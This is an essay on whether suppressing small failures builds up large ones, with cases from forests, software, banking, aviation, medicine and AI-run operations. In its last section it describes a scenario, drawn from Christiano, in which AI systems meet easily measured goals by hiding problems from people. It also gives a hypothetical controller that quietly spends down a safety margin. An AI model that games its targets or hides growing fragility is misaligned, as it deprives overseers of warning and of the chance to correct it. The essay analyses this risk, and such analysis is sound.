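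*Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity and Smoke Emissions* (Kelp et al., 2025) found a smaller effect, using satellite images of land that burned in the 2020 wildfires. Severity was about 16% lower where crews had recently carried out a prescribed burn than on similar land nearby. This isn't directly comparable with the 62% from the older studies, because many of those measured damage on the ground, such as scorched branches and dead trees. Still, anyone planning a large programme should probably not count on 62% everywhere.

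### How much land, and how often

In the review, treatments less than ten years old reduced wildfire severity by 66% on average, compared with 28% for older ones. The real drop in effectiveness may be larger, because the older group included some newer treatments. Only thinning followed by burning still had a clear effect after ten years.

In 2022 the Forest Service announced a plan to treat up to 50 million more acres of federal, state, tribal and private land over ten years. If each acre needs another treatment every decade, crews would have to treat up to 5 million acres a year indefinitely.

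Most of those acres would also not meet a wildfire before the treatment wore off. If 1% of a forest burns each year, a treated acre has roughly a 10% chance of meeting a wildfire within ten years. Kevin Barnett and colleagues similarly found in *Beyond Fuel Treatment Effectiveness* (2016) that wildfires reached 6.8% of treated sites between 1999 and 2013. Managers can improve these odds by treating land near towns or along the routes that fires usually take.

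Letting lightning fires burn can cover more land for less money. Riley, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *A Model-Based Framework to Evaluate Alternative Wildfire Suppression Strategies*, simulated this for the Sierra National Forest in California. When crews fought only human-caused fires, there were more large fires, and land was, on average, more likely to burn. The burned ground limited new fires for five to ten years. A manager who chooses this policy therefore sees more fire at first and may have changed jobs before the protection arrives.

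Letting lightning fires burn is also less reliable than planned burning, because managers can't choose the weather. Davis and colleagues found that in lodgepole pine, the severity of a second wildfire ranged from 28% lower to 519% higher than on land without a recent fire. That fits the earlier evidence that small fires do little to help forests where crown fire is natural.

Smoke is another drawback of prescribed burning. Kelp and colleagues estimated that prescribed burning cut total smoke by about 14% on land that a wildfire later reached, even after counting the smoke from the burn itself. Where no wildfire follows, the burn only adds smoke, although crews can often pick a day when the wind will carry it away from towns.

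### The burn that became the Hermits Peak fire

On 6 April 2022, Forest Service crews began a burn of about 1,200 acres in the mountains of northern New Mexico. Gusts carried embers beyond the burn's boundary that afternoon, and the crews lost control. The resulting Hermits Peak fire later merged with the Calf Canyon fire, which came from piles of branches that crews had lit in January and that had smouldered through the winter. The combined fire, the largest in the state's recorded history, burned more than 341,000 acres and destroyed hundreds of homes.

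The crew had followed an approved plan. In *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022), the Forest Service concluded that the land was much drier than the people planning and lighting the burn had understood. The agency stopped all prescribed burning for about three months. Its chief said that 99.84% of its roughly 4,500 burns a year went as planned. At that rate, about seven burns a year do not go as planned.

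Most escapes do little damage, so the average understates how bad one can be. By the end of 2022, Congress had set aside nearly $4 billion to compensate people for this one. If a disaster that expensive happens once in 20 years, and the agency burns a million acres a year, it adds about $200 to the cost of burning each acre.

That could still be worth paying. The compensation came to nearly $12,000 per burned acre. Suppose an ordinary wildfire near a town does as much damage per acre, and a treated acre has a 10% chance of being hit by one while the treatment lasts. If treatment halves the damage, it saves about $600 an acre on average. In remote forest, where a wildfire might do a tenth of the damage, the saving falls to $60. An escape there would usually cost less too. The case for burning is therefore strongest near towns, where an escape is also most dangerous.

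### How a chaos-engineering experiment runs

Software engineers also cause small failures, mostly to learn from them. A large website consists of hundreds of services, and engineers write backup code for when one of them stops responding. That code rarely runs, so nobody knows whether it works. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined failures in five widely used systems and found that 92% of the catastrophic ones came from software mishandling nonfatal errors.

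At the video company Netflix, a program called Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, report that Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server. They turned the practice into a general method, which works like this for the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

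1. Choose a measure of normal operation. Netflix uses the number of people who start a video each second.
2. State a hypothesis, in this case that the number won't change if the bookmark service fails.
3. Pick two small groups of users at random, and make the bookmark service fail for one of them.
4. Compare the groups. If viewers in the first group can't start videos, the engineers have found a weakness.

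The company later automated these experiments. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, give an example in which each group contains 1% of users. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are there to respond, and together they can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. A monitor checks every second whether viewers can start videos and stops the experiment if too many can't. (Error counts turned out to be so erratic that the engineers had to make the monitor much less sensitive to them.)

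One experiment slowed a service by about 900 milliseconds. Suppose ten workers inside a program each wait 10 milliseconds for an answer from another service. Together they can handle 1,000 requests a second. If each answer takes 900 milliseconds, they can handle only 11 a second, and the program rejects the rest even though nothing has broken. Engineers who tested only for complete failure would have missed this problem. The remedy was to make the workers give up sooner.

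The tool could make a service return an error, and in one experiment the rest of the system coped well with that. But it couldn't reproduce another failure Netflix had experienced, in which all of that service's machines were missing from the directory that other services use to find them. Faults that affect few users are also hard to detect. If a fault stops every viewer with a rare brand of television from starting a video, and they make up 0.1% of the audience, the total number of videos started barely changes.

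About once a month, Netflix also rehearses losing an entire region of Amazon's data centres. It can't switch off Amazon's machines, so engineers redirect viewers to other regions as if that one had failed. The exercise tests the software and gives the staff practice in a way that turning off single servers would not.

### Whether chaos engineering prevents outages

Direct evidence that these drills work is thin. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles and posts by practitioners, 32 of which came from companies selling software tools. The usual success story, which the IEEE Computer Society repeats, is that Netflix avoided an outage that hit Amazon's cloud in 2015. But Netflix had copies of its services in several regions, so it might have avoided the outage without the drills. The drills probably helped, since an untested switch between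 regions often goes wrong, but we can't tell how much from one incident.

A company with hundreds of services could run a proper trial by assigning experiments to a random half of them and comparing outages over the next few years, but nobody seems to have published one. Yuan and colleagues also found that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, so engineers may be able to find many weaknesses without disturbing real users.

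The staff time required has been another obstacle. When Netflix first offered its tool, only a few teams used it regularly, and staff spent a lot of time checking whether the weaknesses it reported were real. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, gave the whole process to AI agents built on the language model GPT-4o. The agents chose the measure and the hypothesis, planned the fault, ran the experiment and then changed the system's settings.

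The team planted a weakness in each of two systems. A small web server was set never to restart after a crash, and an online shop had only one copy of the program that customers see. The agents fixed the server in all five attempts and the shop in four out of five. An attempt on the server took 11 minutes and cost $0.21, while an attempt on the shop took 25 minutes and cost $0.84.

This is good evidence that agents can run such experiments cheaply, and newer models would probably do better. It is weaker evidence that they can find the faults that cause real outages, because both faults here were well known and visible in the settings. The agents also wrote the tests that their repairs had to pass. Kikuta and colleagues restricted the system to development environments, so no customer was at risk.

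### Planned outages and error budgets

Google has deliberately caused outages of Chubby, an internal service that helps programs on different machines coordinate, because it was too reliable. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers built services that could not run without it, and those services went down when it did. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, the staff who run Chubby now check its record each quarter and take it down themselves if real failures haven't already brought availability below the target.

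If Chubby's availability target is 99.99%, for example, it is allowed to be down for about 13 minutes a quarter. If real faults have already taken it down for 3 minutes, staff can switch it off for another 10. Any team that has come to depend on Chubby soon discovers that it has, while the dependence is still easy to remove.

A reliable service increases exposure the way a levee does, because people build more that depends on it. Flooding a suburb every few years to discourage building would do too much damage, but a ten-minute outage on a chosen day does little. The outage also affects the people who built the dependent services, and they can then redesign them.

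Google's *Embracing Risk* defines a service's error budget as the amount of failure its target allows. If the target is to answer 99.999% of queries, the budget is 0.001%, and a fault that makes 0.0002% of queries fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes once a service's failures over the past four weeks exceed its budget.

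Google tolerates these errors because preventing them would cost too much and slow down improvements. In one example, a service earns $1 million, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in only about $900 more. This argument holds even if preventing small errors has no effect on large ones.

An error budget also resembles the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken warned about, since a quiet period allows developers to take more risk, but with a budget they have a measured limit for when to stop. This should work well if errors increase gradually as the margin shrinks, but it gives much less protection if the first sign of trouble is a total outage. A budget that counts failed queries also treats 10,000 scattered errors the same as 10,000 in one minute, although Google acknowledges that the two can do very different harm.

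### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Regulators can't cause a small banking crisis to see which banks survive, so they use simulations instead. In the United States, the Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets. It writes a scenario for a severe recession and uses models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters.

Suppose a bank's capital starts at 12% of its risk-weighted assets and falls to 9% at the worst point of a stress test. The bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of those assets over a year. Its stress capital buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.5%. The basic minimum is 4.5%, so the bank needs 8% in total, and the largest banks need more. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

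The simulation therefore produces a real margin without requiring a failure first, much as a utility can strengthen its lines based on a forecast.

The stress test scenario can also counteract the effect of calm. Under the Federal Reserve's guidelines, unemployment in the severe scenario normally rises to at least 10%, so the simulated rise is larger when the economy is doing well and unemployment is low. Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) describes a rise of nearly 5.5 percentage points, to 10%, in the scenario for the 32 banks tested that year. House prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

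The first such test came during the financial crisis. In May 2009, regulators announced that 19 large banks could lose about $600 billion over two years in a deeper recession, and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion more capital. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2010), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices around the announcement and found that investors had mostly worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much.

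The test also reassured people because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Europe's test in July 2010 was much less convincing. Only 7 of 91 banks failed it. The two largest Irish banks passed, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

### What predictable tests teach banks

Once banks can predict a test, they can prepare for the test instead of for a crisis. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% in a real recession, but the regulator's model predicts 10% for one and 6% for the other. A bank that switches from the first kind to the second cuts its predicted loss without becoming any safer. If every bank does this, they will all hold the loans whose losses the model underestimates.

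In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both tests. The second test therefore revealed little new. This doesn't prove that banks were gaming the test, since their loans may have changed little.

A fixed stress test can fail badly. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing theirs until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. Their regulator had published its model in full and then left it largely unchanged while mortgages became riskier. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen blame the test's failure on the regulator not updating the model and on a scenario that was too mild.

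The Federal Reserve is nevertheless making its test more open. In April 2025 it proposed averaging two years of results, so that banks' requirements would change less from year to year. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it then invited the public to comment on the models and scenarios. In February 2026 it kept the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026).

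Openness lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, and a bank has a reasonable claim to know how a regulator calculated its requirement. The Federal Reserve could publish its models and still limit the gaming by varying the scenarios much more, for example by testing a jump in interest rates one year and a property crash the next. Advance notice of each scenario makes this less effective because it gives banks time to adjust.

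### Giving a river back some of its floods

Dam operators can loosen their control of a river by restoring some of the natural variation in its flow. The Colorado River used to flood the Grand Canyon every spring and rebuild its sandbars, until Glen Canyon Dam ended the floods in 1963. In 1996 the operators released a week-long flood, roughly half the size of a typical flood before the dam. The sandbars grew and then eroded again, partly because the dam also holds back most of the river's sand. Since 2012 the operators have tried to release floods soon after a tributary washes in new sand. Restoring one kind of variation may achieve little if the conditions that made it useful are gone.

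The Dutch programme Room for the River gave rivers more space, the opposite of what Niigata did to the Shinano. After high water forced about 250,000 people to evacuate in 1995, the government spent about €2.3 billion moving dikes back, digging channels and lowering floodplains at more than 30 places. It lowered the dike at the Overdiep polder, an area of low-lying farmland, so that the river can flood it about once every 25 years. This reduces pressure on the dikes that protect towns upstream. About half of the farming families left with compensation, and the others moved into new farmhouses on raised mounds.

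### What makes a deliberate failure worthwhile

A deliberate failure has to stay small even if the people who cause it have misjudged the system. Netflix's cap does this fairly well, because the effects of an experiment on 1% of users normally stay within that group even when the engineers predict them wrongly. A fault can still spread through services that all users share. A prescribed burn depends more on judgement. If the crew underestimates how dry the land is, the fire is both more likely to escape and harder to stop, so it is very important to have spare crews and be willing to cancel.

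The small failure also has to use up the stock that would feed a large one, or expose a weakness that could cause one. For 15 years Yellowstone's managers let small fires burn, but those fires consumed little of the fuel. Triggering avalanches at random likewise had little effect in Cajueiro and Andrade's sandpile model. When a failure exposes a weakness, someone also has to act on it. NASA had years of burned seals to examine before the Challenger disaster, and more of them would probably not have helped.

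People harmed by a deliberate failure should also benefit from it, or agree to it in return for payment. Netflix's viewers may lose a bookmark for a few minutes, but they also get a more reliable service. The families in the Overdiep polder took on a flood risk mainly to protect towns upstream, and the government paid them and rebuilt their farms before the water came. In New Mexico, people lost homes to an escaped burn they had not agreed to, and compensation came only afterwards. Some might have benefited from a successful burn, but a burn programme depends on its neighbours' tolerance and can't continue after many escapes like that one.

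## Where removing small failures has made systems safer

Allowing small failures is worth the damage only if preventing them would do more harm. In aviation, cities and public health, people have worked for decades to prevent small failures, and the large ones have mostly become rarer too. The argument that stability breeds instability fails at a different premise in each case.

### Commercial aviation

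Between 1968 and 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. By 2018 to 2022 the death rate had fallen about 39-fold, to one in 13.7 million, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Big crashes kill the most people, so the rate could hardly have fallen this far if preventing minor failures had made major ones more common.

The latest year, 2025, was worse than average. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average. But two crashes caused 77% of the deaths, and if fatal accidents average six a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in four. Over the longer term, the rate fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

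The second premise of the slogan, that something builds up or gets lost when small failures stop, mostly fails in aviation. A near-collision between two planes doesn't use up anything that would have caused a later crash. Having fewer failures to learn from could still leave investigators short of information, so they have studied smaller and smaller events. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, notes in its account of aviation practice that accidents are now few and have no common causes, so airlines and regulators look for trends in reports and flight data from millions of operations.

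The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how US airline crews can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. In 2017 a crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway by mistake. The investigation found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have misled the next crew too. Other reports showed that pilots were getting used to false alarms from the system that warns of high ground, so engineers and airlines worked to reduce the false alarms.

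The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits its own programme, but also new aircraft and regulations, so it's hard to say how much the reports contributed.

However, large American jet airlines that had more minor events from 1990 to early 1996 had a lower risk of passenger deaths, according to Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). The correlation was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

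This is weak evidence that minor events protect an airline. Barnett and Wang gave no significance test for the correlations. With ten airlines, for example, chance would produce one at least as strong as −0.34, in either direction, about a third of the time. They also found that chance could explain the differences in death risk between the major airlines over a similar period. Recent figures from IATA fit the ordinary view better. Its member airlines had 37% fewer accidents per flight than the industry as a whole from 2021 to 2025, and about a quarter of its fatality risk. (Members may also fly newer planes to better airports.)

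Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major American airlines while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. This is a good reason not to judge an airline by its incident count. More reports can mean that staff are noticing more problems, as may have happened on Norway's railways.

Reports of small failures help prevent large ones only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), safety data had already shown repeated close encounters there, and local controllers had raised concerns. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that the FAA had mostly reviewed these events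 one at a time, checking whether anyone had broken a rule.

### Fires in cities

In February 1904, a spark set fire to packing cases in a Baltimore basement. The fire burned for more than 30 hours and destroyed over 1,500 buildings on 86 blocks. Fire engines came from Washington, but their hoses didn't fit Baltimore's hydrants. Rhodes (2015), in *Conflagration in Baltimore*, cites the historian Peter Charles Hoffer's view that this was the last American fire to destroy a whole city centre from a single source.

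Fast firefighting works well in a city because a large fire usually starts as a small one, and putting out the small one adds little fuel for the next. Unlike a forest, which grows new fuel every year, a house that doesn't burn this year holds about as much wood next year. American cities did accumulate fuel in the 19th century, but that was because people kept putting up wooden buildings.

Wermiel (1993), in *The Development of Fireproof Construction in Great Britain and the United States*, explains that architects helped fire crews by designing floors and walls to confine a fire to part of a building, which gave firefighters time to reach it. After 1904, insurers published a model building code and began to charge less for safer buildings, and cities standardised their hydrants. The economic historians Lionel Frost and Eric Jones think rising incomes mattered more, because they paid for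 bigger plots and less flammable materials. They found that the number of fires was already falling in the 19th century while cities grew, and that planning contributed little to the decline. So firefighting deserves only part of the credit, but there is no sign that it made great fires worse.

The number of fires kept falling long after the great fires had stopped. Boston had 417 major fires in 1975 and 40 in 2012, according to a Boston Globe report quoted in *Fires and the market for fire fighters* (2013).

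Deaths per fire can be a misleading measure of safety. Far fewer people die in US home fires than in 1980, although each reported fire has become slightly more deadly. Between 1980 and 2018, reported home fires fell from 734,000 a year to 363,000, and deaths in them fell from 5,200 to 2,720 (TheBigRedGuide). The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* puts the rate for 2024 at 8.9 deaths per 1,000 fires, up from 7.1 in 1980. Suppression bias could explain some of this increase, if people now prevent more of the mild fires or put them out themselves. Modern furniture also burns faster.

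Great fires have returned at the edges of cities, where wildfires send embers into dense suburbs. In the Oakland fire of 1991, every home in one development caught fire within 16 minutes, according to the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS). The Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles in January 2025 destroyed more than 16,000 structures and killed 32 people, according to AFAC's *When WUI becomes the city* (2026). Crews can stop one small fire before it grows, but they can't reach hundreds that start at once.

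The fuel in these fires was mostly houses. Norlen, Sharma and Escobedo (2026), in *Socio-ecological impacts of the 2025 Los Angeles urban fires*, found that the layout of buildings mattered more than vegetation cover, and research described by Cal Poly identified building density as the main factor in home losses. Past firefighting may still have contributed by making the wildland edge seem safe to build on. According to the IBHS account, the 10 a.m. policy kept most wildfires out of towns in the mid-20th century, just as suburbs were spreading towards the wildland. Building there because it seemed safe would be a levee effect, though population growth would have pushed the suburbs outwards anyway.

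### Vaccination and the build-up of susceptible people

An infectious disease does have a stock, which is the people who can still catch it. Each outbreak of measles reduces that stock, because survivors are immune. Vaccination reduces it too, without making people ill, so it can prevent both small and large outbreaks.

One person with measles infects about 15 others in a population where nobody is immune. That number falls in proportion to the share of people who are susceptible. An outbreak dies out when the number is below 1, so the susceptible share has to stay below 1/15, or 6.7%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that measles infected three to four million Americans a year and killed 400 to 500 before the vaccine arrived in 1963. By 2000, the disease no longer spread continuously in the United States.

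If vaccination coverage is too low, a large measles outbreak can still follow years later. Suppose a campaign cuts the susceptible share to 2%, births add 2% to the population each year, and only 80% of those children become immune. The susceptible share then rises by about 0.4 percentage points a year and passes the 6.7% threshold for a large outbreak after roughly 12 years. During those years, which epidemiologists call the honeymoon period, there may be almost no measles, and officials could easily believe they have beaten it. If 95% of children become immune, the share never rises above about 5%, and a large outbreak can't start unless the unvaccinated live close together.

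Even the poorly run programme prevents most cases. Without a vaccine, nearly every child would eventually catch measles, so about 24% of the population would be infected over those 12 years. With 80% immunity, an epidemic at the end of the period could infect at most 6.7%.

Low vaccination coverage can still do more harm than good if a disease is more harmful when caught later in life. Rubella is usually mild in children but can severely damage a fetus. Greece began vaccinating one-year-olds in about 1975 but reached fewer than half of them during the 1980s. This made infection rarer in childhood, so more girls grew up without immunity. *Increase in Congenital Rubella Occurrence After Immunisation in Greece* (1999), by Takis Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, describes a 1993 epidemic after which 25 babies were born with confirmed congenital rubella, probably the country's largest such outbreak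 since 1950.

Keeping people apart also prevents infections, but it leaves them susceptible. Rachel Baker and colleagues warned in 2020 that restrictions against Covid-19 would let susceptibility to other viruses build up. Respiratory syncytial virus, which mainly endangers babies and old people, almost disappeared in the United States that winter, then surged the following summer, outside its usual season.

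### Why small earthquakes don't prevent large ones

Small earthquakes relieve some of the strain on a fault, but they release far too little energy to prevent a large one. Earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller are about ten times as common, but each releases about 1/32 of the energy.

| Magnitude | Number, for each magnitude 6 | Energy of each | Energy of all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
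| 5 | 10 | 1/32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/1,000 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1/32,000 | 0.03 |

A magnitude 6 earthquake releases as much energy as 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4, but only about 100 of magnitude 4 occur for each one of magnitude 6. If someone could prevent all the magnitude 4 earthquakes and their energy went into magnitude 6 earthquakes instead, there would be about 10% more magnitude 6 earthquakes. Where faults also produce magnitudes 7 and 8, earthquakes up to magnitude 5 account for only about 3% of the total energy.

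The third premise, that preventing small failures makes large ones worse, is true here, but the effect is small. Even so, a 10% rise would be too much to accept for preventing magnitude 4 earthquakes, which rarely do much damage. The figures are stronger evidence against the usual remedy, which is to cause small failures deliberately. Engineers can trigger earthquakes by pumping fluid underground, but they would need 900 extra magnitude 4 shocks to make up the difference, and they can't reliably keep them small. Wastewater disposal in Oklahoma probably triggered a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in 2016.

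Some faults release strain through slow creep. Along part of the San Andreas fault in central California, the two sides slide past each other by a few centimetres a year, which releases most of the strain there without a large earthquake.

### Risk compensation

A safety measure can also fail because people respond to it by taking more risk. Risk compensation is the share of a safety gain that changed behaviour undoes:

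share undone = 1 − (actual gain ÷ gain if behaviour had stayed the same).

Suppose a device would prevent 200 of 1,000 deaths if everyone drove as before. If it prevents only 150, drivers have undone 25% of the gain. If they undo 100%, the device prevents no deaths, and deaths increase only if they undo more than that. If they undo 130%, for example, deaths rise to 1,060.

The best-known claim that drivers offset a large share of a safety gain comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices such as seat belts. Peltzman estimated that drivers had offset virtually all of this gain. Some of the data suggested that fewer people had died inside cars but more pedestrians had been killed. Even if Peltzman was right, the rules had failed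 to reduce total deaths but had not increased them.

Later research on seat belts found much less compensation. In *Risk Reduction or Risk Compensation?* (1991), William Evans and John Graham found that state laws requiring belts clearly saved car occupants' lives, and found only weak evidence that the laws put others in more danger. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths by less than the government had estimated, but that wearing them had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. If belts had made people drive much more dangerously, those deaths should have risen.

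Antilock brakes support Peltzman's argument better than seat belts do. In a Munich trial, taxi drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively than those without them and had about as many accidents. A long-term American government study by Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang (2009) found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, although nonfatal crashes fell. The difference may be that drivers notice the improved braking every time they stop, whereas a seat belt changes nothing until a crash.

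The same measure works for levees. In the earlier example, a doubling of exposure undid 60% of the levee's gain, so total losses still fell even though an extreme flood would do twice the damage. The slogan can therefore be true of extreme losses when the share of the gain undone is below 100%, but it is true of total losses only when that share is above 100%.

Pricing insurance according to risk can reduce the carelessness that insurance encourages. In 1916 the zoologist Maynard Metcalf complained that fire insurance had removed people's motive to prevent fires. Rhodes explains that insurers at the time of the Baltimore fire typically gave no discount for fire-resistant construction. Once premiums depended on a building's construction, owners had a reason to make it safer.

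### Five questions about a small failure

These cases suggest five questions for anyone deciding whether to prevent a small failure or let it happen:

1. Does a small failure release a stock? If it releases very little, allowing it won't make later failures much smaller.
2. Does the stock have another outlet? Vaccination and thinning can do the same job with less damage.
3. Do people respond by more than the gain? This includes managers who cut maintenance after several quiet years, as well as drivers and homebuyers.
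4. Do large failures grow out of small ones? If so, stopping the small ones prevents some of the large ones directly.
5. Does cost rise more than proportionally with size? If so, even a modest increase in large failures can outweigh many small ones prevented.

| Case | Releases a stock? | Another outlet? | Response exceeds the gain? | Large grow out of small? | Cost more than proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
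| Fire in dry pine forest | yes | thinning, planned burns | unclear | yes | probably, near towns |
| Fire in a city | hardly | not needed | no sign of it | yes | yes, once crews can't keep up |
| Airline incident | no | not needed | no | sometimes | probably not |
| Measles outbreak | yes | vaccination | not while coverage holds | yes | if hospitals fill up |
| Small earthquake | very little | creep on some faults | – | seldom | yes |
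| Flood stopped by a levee | no | not needed | in some places | no | for uninsured families |

Preventing a small failure is safe, whatever the answers to the other questions, if the failure wouldn't have reduced a built-up hazard, such as fuel in a forest, and people don't respond by taking on enough extra risk to outweigh the gain. If people do take on that much risk, it may be better to restrict their risk-taking than to allow the failures again. Floodplain rules may have restricted it behind American levees, and capital rules can restrict it at banks with insured deposits.

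The hardest cases are small failures that reduce a built-up hazard, such as fuel, but can also grow into large failures. Suppose managers let 100 remote fires burn, and each has a 1% chance of becoming a large fire. On average one will, so the policy reduces the number of large fires only if burning the fuel prevents more than one later. In a dry pine forest, managers can improve the odds by choosing which fires to leave alone and in what weather. The policy would probably fail in chaparral, where even young shrubs can carry a large fire.

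## How AI-run operations could hide growing fragility

Companies now use AI to balance power supplies, price loans and repair software, and it corrects many small faults before anyone notices them. This usually improves service, but it could also leave people with no sign that a system's safety margin is shrinking.

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described an early version of this worry. In this scenario, people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing complaints about the police, and the systems meet some of these goals by hiding the problem. Occasional failures would alert people to the danger, but if people became good at preventing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Many automated systems could then fail together during a war or a serious cyberattack, when nobody could manage without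 them.

This could happen only if people's precautions prevented medium-sized failures but left the largest ones possible. That could be the case if AI handles disturbances up to a certain size and fails completely beyond it. The argument also depends on people heeding a medium-sized failure, and NASA's experience with burned seals gives some reason to doubt that they would. Christiano described a scenario but gave no data. The evidence concerns five narrower mechanisms, and much of it comes from ordinary automation.

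### Spending the margin

An owner who sees a steady service may conclude that its spare capacity is unnecessary. For example, a power network might have a reserve of 20%, meaning it can supply 20% more than people normally use. Sudden local changes in demand cause one small failure a day, which costs 1 unit. A shock larger than the reserve brings down the whole network and costs 3,000 units.

The owner installs an AI controller that shifts demand within seconds, and the daily faults disappear. After a quiet year or two, the owner sells off spare plant until the reserve is 5%. A 10% jump in demand, which would once have used up half the reserve, now causes a blackout. If shocks above 20%, 10% and 5% come once in 50, 10 and 3 years on average, the losses are as follows:

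| | Small failures per year | Large failures | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% reserve, no controller | 365 | one in 50 years | 425 |
| 20% reserve, controller | 0 | one in 50 years | 60 |
| 10% reserve, controller | 0 | one in 10 years | 300 |
| 5% reserve, controller | 0 | one in 3 years | 1,000 |

The controller on its own cuts losses by 86%. With a reserve of 10%, the owner is still better off than at the start, but at 5% the yearly loss has more than doubled. Selling the plant also saves money, which could justify part of the cut in the reserve. The owner may not discover the mistake for a while, because even at 5% there is a 51% chance of two years without a large failure.

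The controller could make the same mistake on its own if its designers reward it for steady service and low costs. If the largest shock in its training data was 4%, a 5% reserve would have worked as well as a 20% reserve on every day in that data, and would have cost less. The result would resemble highly optimized tolerance, in which a system handles common events well but is vulnerable to rare ones.

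Google's data centres show both the pressure to give up safety margin for efficiency and that an owner can resist it. DeepMind reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that an AI controlling the cooling was saving about 30% of the energy. The company deliberately kept the AI within narrow limits and acknowledged that this gave up some savings. Nobody seems to have measured whether reserves usually shrink after AI takes over a system, so the claim that they do is still an inference from older cases, such as the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken described.

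A smaller reserve is sometimes just as safe as a larger one. A power line can carry more on a cold day than on a hot one. Operators who track the temperature know the line's real limit more accurately, so they can safely use capacity that a fixed limit would leave idle.

### Fewer incidents and weaker skills

If ten engineers handle 100 incidents a year, each sees about ten. If AI resolves 95 of them, each engineer sees about one every two years, and it will be one that the AI couldn't solve. In 1983, Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where operators got less practice but still had to handle what the automation couldn't. The best evidence of this problem with AI comes from medicine.

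In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

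The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after the clinics introduced it. The season or some other change could also have contributed to the fall. The evidence is limited to two three-month periods in one country.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

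| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. The 36.3% afterwards isn't evidence that they had learned from it. By then they were seeing older patients with more symptoms, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

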